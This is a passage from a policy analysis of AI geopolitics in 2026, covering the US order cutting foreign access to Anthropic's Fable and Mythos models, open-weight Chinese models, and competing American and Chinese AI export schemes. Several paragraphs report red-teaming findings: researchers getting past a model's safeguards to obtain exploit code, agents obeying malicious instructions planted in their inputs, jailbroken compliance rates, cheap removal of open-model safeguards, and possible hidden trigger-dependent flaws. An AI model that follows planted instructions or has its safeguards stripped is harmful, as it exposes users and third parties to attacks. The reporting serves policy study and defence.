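The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that many less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses. If so, Washington had cut off its allies from a capability that a Chinese model already had.

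Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason, warning of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and allowed foreign staff at those organisations and at Anthropic to use it. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models so that officials could test them before release.

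### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

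The department regularly sends private letters of this kind to companies that sell chip equipment, usually about particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that applying one to every foreigner in the world was new. Members of Congress asked in a letter on 18 June whether the department had followed the required consultation process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

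The department faced a harder problem because a person who uses Fable never receives the model, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had long held that remote use was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the department might point to distillation, arguing that access amounts to handing over the technology if a user can copy a model's abilities from enough of its answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because the regulations treat human-readable source code as technology that a company can release to a foreigner, but exclude the version that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from that version to the source code.

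A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Lifting the order a week later restored the service but left the legal question unresolved. If the distillation argument succeeded, Washington could treat almost any foreign use of a frontier model as an export, and every promise of hosted access would depend on a licence.

### How allies and China reacted

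The order changed little for lawful users in China, because Anthropic already refused to serve them. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), a commentary in the state-run *China Daily*, compared the order to Cold War tactics and said it showed Washington tightening its hold on frontier AI. Chinese officials deciding whether to trust an American offer could see that friendly countries had lost their access in one evening, without warning.

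Those countries reacted badly. The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters that it is "never a good idea to have one option". European politicians from rival parties renewed their calls for AI that Europe controls. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal.

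The Next Web (2026) reports that the EU negotiated with the White House to recover its access, because Anthropic could not restore it without the US government's permission. OpenAI was also affected. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington asked the company to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first.

The interruption was short, and an ally could reasonably decide that the best American models were still worth using. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that no other country was close enough in data centres or chip production to make Washington hesitate. But he expected Chinese models, especially those that users can download and run themselves, to become an attractive back-up for some purposes.

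## Open-weight models as a benefit that cannot be withdrawn

On 13 June 2026, the day after Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, the Chinese company Z.AI (Zhipu) released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download (*US Locks Down Its Best AI; China Opens Its Own*, 2026). People who downloaded it that week can still run it, whatever Z.AI, Beijing or Washington has decided since. This security is the main attraction of open weights for a country that fears losing its supplier. The supplier gives up nearly all its influence over the copy.

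### What the supplier gives up

A downloaded model runs without an internet connection, so the developer can't read or refuse the user's requests. The user can also train the model further, for example on a hospital's records, or to remove behaviour the developer wanted it to have.

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) summarises a Chinese legal paper on why open weights matter to a government. A foreign hosted model takes data out of the country and can't be properly inspected, and its owner can cut off access at any time. A model hosted by a domestic company would solve the first two problems, but the company could still end the service. A ministry, bank or army can run the model offline and adapt it to classified data only if it has the weights. The legal paper is about China's own models, but the same reasoning applies to a lagging state that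 accepts weights from the leader.

Open weights avoid the commitment problem for any version already released. The recipient already has the model, so it doesn't have to trust the leader to keep supplying it or worry about what the next president will do.

But a release makes a poor inducement because it is irreversible. If China downloaded an American model and then broke its side of a bargain, Washington couldn't take the model back. It also couldn't reserve the model for countries that had accepted its terms, since everyone else could download it too. A leader could instead promise a series of releases in return for continued restraint, much as the leader in Stafford and Trager's model hands over one older discovery for each new one. The leader could still break that promise, but the recipient would keep everything already released. Washington could also send the weights privately to one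 government and attach conditions, but anyone there with access to the files could leak them.

### What the recipient still needs

The recipient needs chips to run the model. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2,800 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least

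2,800 / 141 ≈ 20 chips.

The 20 chips needed to store the model's parameters would cost about $700,000, at about $35,000 each including the server, and processing requests takes more memory. Storing the parameters less precisely would reduce the cost, but a national health service would need to run many copies. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, says the hardware for running the most capable open models at full capacity costs millions of dollars. A country that can't afford this would have to rent chips, and the cloud provider could then cut it off.

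A country that downloads an open model will also want newer versions. If the model is three months behind the frontier at download and the developer releases nothing more, the country's copy will be 15 months behind a year later. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes how national AI projects often adapt someone else's open model. Six of them, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones, relied wholly or partly on models from the French company Mistral. Other projects may have to find a new starting point if Meta, once the leading American publisher of open weights, keeps its future frontier models closed.

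The recipient could try to improve its copy without the developer's help, but it usually doesn't know exactly how the developer made the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. By contrast, a Swiss public consortium released the weights, data and training code of its national model, which gives other countries a much better chance of learning to build one.

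Licences are a weaker form of control. The MIT licence on GLM-5.2 allows almost any use, but some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). A licence can't disable a copy, so a government could ignore it in an emergency, though a company that did so might be sued.

Users also build tools, tests and specialised versions around a model, which makes switching to another one expensive. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on the Hugging Face website. This dependence resembles the hold CUDA gives Nvidia, though it is probably weaker, because a customer service program that sends ordinary text to Qwen can send the same text to another model.

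### Political bias and hidden flaws

Whoever downloads a model also gets the developer's choices about what it should say. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body that tests AI, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models.

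The centre also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks for a user, and put malicious instructions in the material they worked with. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents using the American models. When testers used a common technique to get round safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

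In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that adding irrelevant political details to a programming request could make DeepSeek's R1 write less secure software. Without such details, 19 per cent of the programs had severe security flaws. When CrowdStrike said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27 per cent. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights itself, so the effect came from the model and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

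Neither study shows that DeepSeek planted flaws deliberately, and CrowdStrike's result could be an accidental effect of political training. Both studies concern models from 2025, so they are weak evidence about the newest ones. But they give recipients good reason to test a model before relying on it. A recipient that notices a model repeating propaganda can retrain it. A flaw triggered only by a rare phrase would be much harder to find, because the weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read like an ordinary program. A Chinese ministry would have the same difficulty checking an American model.

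### How far behind open models are

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models depend on what researchers measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open models take to match scores that closed models reached earlier. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests. Mozilla bases its estimate on data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

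| Estimate | What it covers | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, on the same day | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | The best open models since January 2026 | Four months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | Four to six months |
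| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | Eight to ten months |

The difference between public and private tests matters most to a country choosing a model. Developers can tune models for public test questions, or the questions can end up in the training data by accident, so public scores may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are in ordinary use.

Even so, the gap has narrowed a lot. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* averaged four tests and set the best result of each period at 100. Meta's open Llama 2 scored about 40 when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76. In December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 scored 94 against 96 for GPT-4o. Distillation explains some of this progress, though nobody knows how much.

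These estimates show what AI a country without its own developers can get for free. Most of the best open-weight models now come from China. None of the estimates compares two governments' best AI, because companies also have unreleased models.

### Who uses Chinese models

Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models overtook downloads of American ones for the first time in 2025, and they describe rapid uptake in Africa and Latin America. Singapore's national AI programme built one of its models on Qwen. Download counts only roughly indicate use, since one company may download a model many times and another may download it once and serve millions of people.

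American companies use Chinese models too. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Qwen. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on the model (Washington Examiner: *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*, 2026). The two House committees also questioned DoorDash, a delivery company, and Anysphere, which makes the coding program Cursor. The committees concluded that American companies use Chinese models widely but that much of this use is hard to track. A company can rename a downloaded model and build it into a product without telling customers where the model came from.

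In their July letter to DoorDash, the committees conceded that companies may choose Chinese models for good reasons, including lower costs and greater customisation (House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026)).

### Why Chinese companies give models away

Z.AI's Li Zixuan explained the commercial reasons for releasing weights in an interview that Cheung and Wang quote. The company's flagship model was closed in 2024, but DeepSeek's success with R1 showed that a company could become famous by releasing its weights and still earn money from hosted access. Li added that Americans would not trust a Chinese company's hosted service, so Z.AI had to publish its weights to enter the American market. If Li is right, Chinese companies release weights partly because foreign customers already fear surveillance and interruption.

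Chinese developers also have too few chips to serve the world. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power. When a developer releases its weights, users abroad pay for the chips that run the model. Outside programmers improve the model for free, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to it because they can see its inner workings. Releasing weights therefore helps China's campaign for self-reliance as well as the recipients.

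The Chinese government has broader aims. Official documents promise to help poorer countries develop AI, and Webster thinks that people who build on Chinese models might think better of China and buy more of its cloud services. Zhang Huibin, who co-wrote the legal paper that Cheung and Wang summarise, expects recipients to accept Chinese technical standards along with the models, which he calls "using technology to carry rules".

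These motives don't make the benefit less real, but they suggest that Chinese companies could stop releasing open models if they got enough chips, or enough loyal customers, to earn more from closed ones. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* warns that the Chinese government's support for open models is not guaranteed to continue.

### Whether China has begun to hold models back

Some Chinese developers already keep their best models closed. ByteDance has not released the weights of its Doubao models, and Alibaba sold Qwen 3 Max only as a hosted service. In 2026 Alibaba also withheld the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6. Webster thinks this was for business reasons, because Alibaba has a large cloud business and can sell other services to customers who come for the model. Alibaba then released the weights of its top model again with Qwen 3.8, but asked outside companies that host the model for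 a share of their revenue. This looks more like an experiment with pricing than the start of a general move away from open weights.

The Chinese government, however, has begun to develop legal means of restricting foreign access. In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source releases.

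*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports the thresholds for large models given by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV: more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. A successor to Kimi K3 with the same 2.8 trillion parameters would exceed the parameter threshold. The account said DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained permission for open releases and overseas licensing, so the first results were permissive.

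The draft also exempts hosted access through apps, websites and APIs, which Chinese companies could later switch off. Beijing thus proposes to watch open-weight releases most closely, though it could not reverse them. This is sensible for a government worried about misuse, but a foreign customer would prefer the opposite.

The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke, describes anxiety abroad that Beijing may "pull the plug" on tools people now depend on. Beijing can't disable the copies they already have, but it can stop the release of the next version. That would hurt a start-up whose competitors use newer models much more than a ministry that uses its model to summarise documents.

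### Washington's fear of dependence

The American debate intensified in July 2026, when people in Washington began discussing bans on open-weight models by country of origin and labels showing where models came from. According to Mozilla, Washington decided against a ban. By October, according to Zhou, the American response consisted mainly of procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for domestic competitors. In November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a rule that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped this would discourage companies from using them without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

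In their November report, the two House committees compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described China's approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This is close to what Lutnick said about selling Nvidia chips to China, and the American lawmakers reacted to it much as Chinese officials had reacted to Lutnick's remarks.

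The comparison with Huawei works better for hidden flaws than for dependence. A carrier needs its equipment supplier for repairs and updates. The committees are right that replacing a model could take months, but if Alibaba abandoned Qwen, Airbnb's copy would keep answering customers while Airbnb tested a replacement. The committees' stronger point is that nobody can easily find all the products that contain a flawed model.

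Restrictions would also be hard to design. Export controls are meant to govern what leaves the United States, whereas Congress is worried about models coming in. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so controls have to apply at the right chokepoints. American courts might also treat weights as speech. Vagle (2026) thinks the law on this is unclear and, in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections either way.

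Another response is to offer better models. The committees' first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative, and in August Microsoft (2026) published a letter arguing that American leadership in AI depends on a strong open ecosystem. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* goes further, calling policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest threat to that leadership. Good American open models would give companies a substitute for Qwen without a ban. They would also give Chinese developers free access to American work, a difficult tradeoff for a government that has spent four years restricting chips.

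Europeans also worry about depending on either the United States or China. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that uncritically adopting Chinese open models replaces one dependency with another. Adopters would depend on Chinese developers for future versions, but this dependency seems milder than relying on a hosted American model, which Washington can cut off within hours.

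### Capabilities too dangerous to release

Everyone who downloads a model, including criminals and the leader's enemies, gets all its capabilities. The developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but the House committees estimated that removing such safeguards from Z.AI's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing power. Anthropic could offer Fable to the public and the less restricted Mythos to trusted partners because it ran both on machines it controlled. It couldn't have given the two groups different levels of access if it had published the weights.

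Computer security shows how quickly this problem is growing. A joint American and British government analysis cited by Webster rated the offensive cyber abilities of leading Chinese models well below those of the best American ones, but found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks. But in September 2026, an American developer reported that Z.AI's newest open model could build complete attacks by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

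Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox web browser. Firefox's developers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the change to find the flaw. For six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each.

Delay can make a release safer if defenders use the time well. During the five months between Mythos Preview and its open rival, Anthropic's partners could look for flaws and repair them. But the Firefox experiment shows that a published repair can help an attacker, and many organisations install updates slowly. Delay helps less with biological weapons, because no software update can protect people from a new disease. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes deciding how openly to release each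 model by assessing its risks and requiring developers to demonstrate its safety. Under such a rule, some models might never qualify for open release, however old they were.

Chinese officials have so far accepted these risks. Webster suggests that they may feel able to wait because American developers are likely to encounter new dangers first. If a danger looked serious, Beijing could stop the next Chinese release. A leader has no one ahead of it to encounter dangers first, so it has more reason to hold back its newest models.

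An older open model, like hosted access to an older model, would be worth much more to a country without frontier models than to China. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, is roughly three months further behind the frontier than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. To give China a better general model than it has, an American company would have to publish one less than about three months old, which anyone, including North Korea, could download the same day.

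## American and Chinese AI offers to other countries

Any country can download a Chinese open-weight model, but to use one widely it also needs chips, a data centre and people who can run them. The United States and China have each set up a scheme to supply some of this. The United States promotes complete systems sold by American companies, while China has founded an international organisation and promised training for developing countries. Both are competing for countries without frontier models, such as Indonesia and Brazil.

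### What Washington is selling

The White House's executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, issued on 23 July 2025, set up the American AI Exports Program. The order's stated aims are to keep the United States ahead in AI and to make other countries less reliant on AI from America's adversaries. Eight days earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said he wanted Chinese developers addicted to American technology, so the administration apparently objects to dependence on Chinese suppliers but not on American ones.

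Companies join the programme by forming a consortium and offering a full-stack export package, which bundles everything a customer needs to use AI. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each package to cover five layers: hardware and infrastructure (including chips, data centre storage and cloud services), data preparation, models, security, and applications for fields such as health or farming.

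An American company must lead each consortium, and at least 51 per cent of the value of the hardware should come from manufacturing in the United States. A consortium that falls short can still be accepted if the Commerce Secretary decides that its package serves the national interest. Many packages may need this exception, because many of the best American-designed chips are made by TSMC in Taiwan.

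The rules on models are stricter. Americans must normally own at least 51 per cent of the company behind a model, and the department will not accept any package that includes an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. Chinese companies also cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners. A country whose main cloud company is Chinese-owned would therefore need someone else to install the system.

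A consortium must be able to supply all five layers, but customers don't have to buy them all. The US government will present the packages to foreign buyers and may speed up export reviews, but it doesn't promise to approve any licence, so a foreign government could choose one of these packages and still be refused the chips.

The order's financing options include loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and insurance against political risk. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the US Export-Import Bank started an initiative called ExportAI in May 2026 to support exports chosen under the programme. A poorer country may care more about who offers cheap credit than about whose chips are best.

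Companies had submitted 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that David Fogel, a Commerce official, called this three times what the department had expected. Former Commerce officials told Politico that it was far fewer than expected, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), an article from the Berlin think tank GPPi. The number is weak evidence about demand, because applicants did not need a foreign buyer.

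On 16 November 2026 the department named the first 33 consortia. By then officials were calling AI "Super Intelligence" and had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the packages, in which Salesforce, which sells business software, would run AI agents on its own and other companies' models, using American cloud infrastructure. From 30 November, companies could also apply to join for a single deal without offering all five layers.

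Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it is unclear what the programme adds. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using it to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The programme would do more for American influence if it helped where a government was about to choose a Chinese supplier. The call for proposals favours such markets but doesn't name any.

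The State Department runs a separate initiative, Pax Silica, to make AI supply chains more secure. Germany and the EU joined in June 2026. In August the department launched a Pax Silica scheme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Pax Silica's members are partly suppliers, whereas foreign countries in the exports programme are mainly customers. A country that supplies something American companies need is better placed to object if Washington cuts it off.

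### The agreement with the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has gone further than most countries in building its AI plans around American chips. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), an essay by two scholars in Shanghai, the UAE accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports equivalent to as many as 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to two companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

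On 10 July 2026, Washington relaxed the terms, letting the UAE government and approved companies buy advanced AI chips without a licence (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The approved companies include G42 (the UAE's leading AI company), its subsidiary Core42, and American firms operating in the UAE, such as Amazon and xAI. The UAE was the first Arab country to receive this trusted export status, which Washington calls A:5 (Ata, 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*).

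The Commerce Department justified the change partly by citing the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. It also cited trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. These are good reasons to reward an ally, but they have little to do with how well the UAE would secure the chips. The UAE could also lose the exemption in a political dispute if its political support helped win it.

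The chips are meant for a campus in Abu Dhabi. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* gives the campus's planned capacity as five gigawatts, including a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, which G42 plans to build. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, hopes the UAE will become a supplier itself by selling AI services abroad.

Much less exists so far. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna, G42's data centre company, has finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and is now preparing them for operation. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported the same milestone on 8 December. That is 4 per cent of the planned five gigawatts. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips uses very roughly 135 kilowatts, so the two buildings could power about

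200,000 / 135 × 72 ≈ 107,000 chips.

This is about three times the number authorised in November 2025, though finished buildings don't show how many chips have arrived.

If relations went bad, the UAE would keep the chips it owns but would need new ones within a few years. Removing Huawei equipment also made it harder for the UAE to change suppliers, which in Hirschman's terms increases American influence, whatever the security benefits. Emirati investments in the United States give American companies a reason to defend the relationship, but Washington could freeze those investments, as it froze Japan's assets in 1941.

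Qatar's agreement gives American companies a larger role. It allows exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), published on 23 November. Qatar's national AI company, QAI, may receive 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The agreement sets rules on physical and remote access and requires checks on customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance.

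If relations with Qatar broke down, Washington could order the American operators to stop serving Qatari customers. Qatar would then lose access to two-thirds of the promised chips, though QAI's own chips would keep working. A Gulf government that wants to avoid interruptions should therefore care more about who operates the chips than about the total number.

### What Beijing is offering

China's main diplomatic answer is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Brazil, Venezuela,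 Ethiopia and Cameroon.

WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai and lies outside the UN system, though UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. He called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi Jinping had proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said every nation needed a seat at the table. His attendance helped China present WAICO as more than a Chinese club.

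Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. These aims are so general that a government risks little by signing. A founding member can keep all its American technology and still tell voters that it has a voice in AI governance.

Xi described WAICO as a response to the call of the Global South, broadly the world's developing countries. His most concrete promise at the launch was 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years. Even if China reserved them all for the other 28 founding members, each would get only about 36 places a year. That could make a real difference to a small country's civil service, but it is far too few to build an AI industry.

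One advantage of training is that China can't take it back, but what the recipient gains depends on what the course teaches. An engineer who learns to train and test models can use those skills on any company's chips, while one who mostly learns to operate Chinese products will probably recommend buying more of them.

WAICO doesn't solve the chip shortage. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand in China, so for now Beijing has much less hardware to offer than Washington. The most valuable part of the Chinese offer is probably the open-weight models, but Chinese companies would have released them anyway, and countries outside WAICO can download them too.

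### How each side reads the other's offer

The Fudan essay argues that the United States is becoming the gatekeeper of the world's AI infrastructure. In this account, Washington sells computing power on terms that reveal buyers' plans and bring their money to America. A data centre on another country's soil could work in practice like an American "enclave", because American officials could inspect its machines and records.

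Much of this criticism concerns a draft rule on chip exports that Washington withdrew on 13 March 2026, eleven days before Fudan published the essay. The draft would have sorted buyers by the number of chips they wanted:

| Purchase, in Nvidia GB300 chips | Reported treatment |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | Exemption from normal licensing, with checks on the customer |
| Larger clusters | Approval from the US government before applying for a licence |
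| More than 200,000 for one company | Security assurances from the host government, and investment in American AI |

Judging the exports programme by a rule that Washington dropped would be unfair. Fudan's scholars do distinguish the two, and they acknowledge that the packages could make buying AI much simpler for foreign governments. But later events support part of their reading. Under the agreement with Qatar, signed eight months afterwards, American officials monitor compliance. The UAE had already combined large chip purchases with enormous investments in the United States.

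The scholars also expect the policy to split the world into two camps, a closed one around the United States and another that has to develop its own technology. They think Washington will lose moral standing by charging for access to something it could have treated as a global public good. This comparison is slightly too favorable to China, since Chinese companies also release models partly to win customers, and Beijing has proposed its own controls on AI exports.

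American critics of the Chinese offer make a similar argument about influence. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2026) argues that wider use of Chinese models increases China's soft power and earns money for its laboratories. The House committees that compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment worried that users would find the models hard to replace.

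Both sides are describing the influence effect that Hirschman identified, but the Chinese complaint has more direct evidence, because American agreements openly require monitoring and the removal of a competitor's equipment. The American complaint depends more on what China might do later, since neither Beijing nor a Chinese developer can switch off a model that someone else has downloaded. The American complaint would be stronger if a country also bought Chinese data centres and relied on Chinese engineers to maintain them.

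### European worries about lock-in

Europe is a less likely target for the exports programme than Brazil, Indonesia or Kenya, where GPPi expects much of the effort to go. But European governments already use a lot of American technology, and the brief withdrawal of Fable and Mythos in June showed how quickly they could lose some of it.

GPPi offers two readings of the programme. One is that the administration has no coherent plan. Its departments disagree about whether to promote or restrict exports, and they are relying on companies to decide what to sell and where. The other is that the programme is an aggressive trade policy tool that could draw other countries further into systems that American companies control. GPPi thinks the truth is probably a mixture.

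The danger in the second reading is that Washington could make access to a restricted product, such as the best model, depend on buying American technology at every other layer. A European government that wanted the model for its hospitals might then have to give up a European cloud company. The published rules don't require this, since buyers can choose individual layers, but negotiators could still ask for it.

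European regulation could also become part of the bargaining. The July 2025 order requires the State Department to analyse foreign regulatory measures that may make American products less competitive. Any government may reasonably help its exporters this way, but European officials could find it harder to enforce a rule against an American AI company when they also need its newest model.

In exceptional cases, the rules allow a "national champion" to supply the model or most of the hardware in a package, but only for its home country. GPPi gives the example of the French company Mistral, which could supply the model for a package sold in France. This exception wouldn't allow Mistral to supply the model for a package sold in Germany.

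Mistral's open-weight models could still reach Germany by another route, because a foreign open-weight model qualifies if an American company installs, adapts, secures and supports it. That company would then have the relationship with the customer, which is often the more profitable part of the business, so Mistral would gain users but might get little else.

Other European firms, including Nokia, Ericsson, Schneider Electric, SAP and Siemens, showed some enthusiasm when the Commerce Department asked for comments on the programme. They make equipment or software that American packages may need, so they could sell more if the programme succeeds. European governments therefore face pressure from their companies to join a system that may make Europe more dependent on American technology.

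GPPi advises governments to decide layer by layer where they will accept dependence and where they will pay for an alternative, which seems more realistic than trying to replace everything. For example, an electricity company might run its control systems on an open model it hosts itself and let office staff use whichever American model is best.

### Chinese models on American chips

The American programme excludes Chinese models, but the hardware it exports can run them. Bresnick points out that American-owned data centres rent chips to companies that run models, including Chinese ones, for customers around the world. At least 16 such companies headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Nvidia also provides resources to help companies run Chinese open models on its chips.

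American chips and data centres let DeepSeek and Moonshot reach more foreign users. China would struggle to serve these users because it is short of chips. Some of the income may also go to China, since Moonshot requires companies that serve Kimi K3 and have more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate terms with it.

The remote access rule of November 2026 doesn't address this, because it restricts computing power supplied to Chinese companies, and here an American or Malaysian company is running the model for its own customers. The bar in the exports programme is also easy to get round. It limits what a consortium can put in its package, but a ministry that owned the chips could presumably download Qwen onto them the day after the sale.

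Washington could forbid buyers to run Chinese models, though this would be hard to check without monitoring how they used their machines. Such a ban would also confirm the Fudan scholars' description of American "enclaves".

Combining American chips with a Chinese model is attractive to the recipient because it may be cheaper than a complete American package, though the recipient still depends on Washington when it needs more chips.

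### Whether two suppliers protect a recipient

A second supplier reduces dependence only if it can replace what the first one withholds. A country that loses hosted access to Claude can switch to a Chinese model fairly quickly, provided it has chips to run it on. If the same country loses access to Nvidia's chips, a Chinese model can't replace them, and Huawei may have no chips to sell. American and Chinese suppliers compete in models, but the United States and its allies are still close to being the only source of advanced chips for export.

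| Offer | Who can cut it off | Who can watch its use | What the recipient keeps | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American hosted model | The company or Washington | The company | Past answers and any skills learned | A Chinese open model, if chips are available |
| Chips owned by a Gulf company | Washington, for new chips | The owner, and US officials as far as the agreement allows | Chips already installed | Very little at the same scale |
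| Chips that American companies operate in the Gulf | The operator or Washington | The operator, and US officials checking compliance | Any data and models already copied | Chips the country owns |
| Chinese open-weight model | Nobody, for downloaded versions | Only whoever runs it | The weights | American or European open models |
| Chinese training places | Beijing, for future places | Nobody, after the course | Knowledge | Other countries' universities |

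Keeping a substitute ready also costs money. In an invented example, losing an American service would cost a country 100. If it spends 10 a year on maintaining a Chinese model as a backup, the loss falls to 30. With p as the yearly chance of a cut-off, the backup is worth having when

10 + 30p < 100p,

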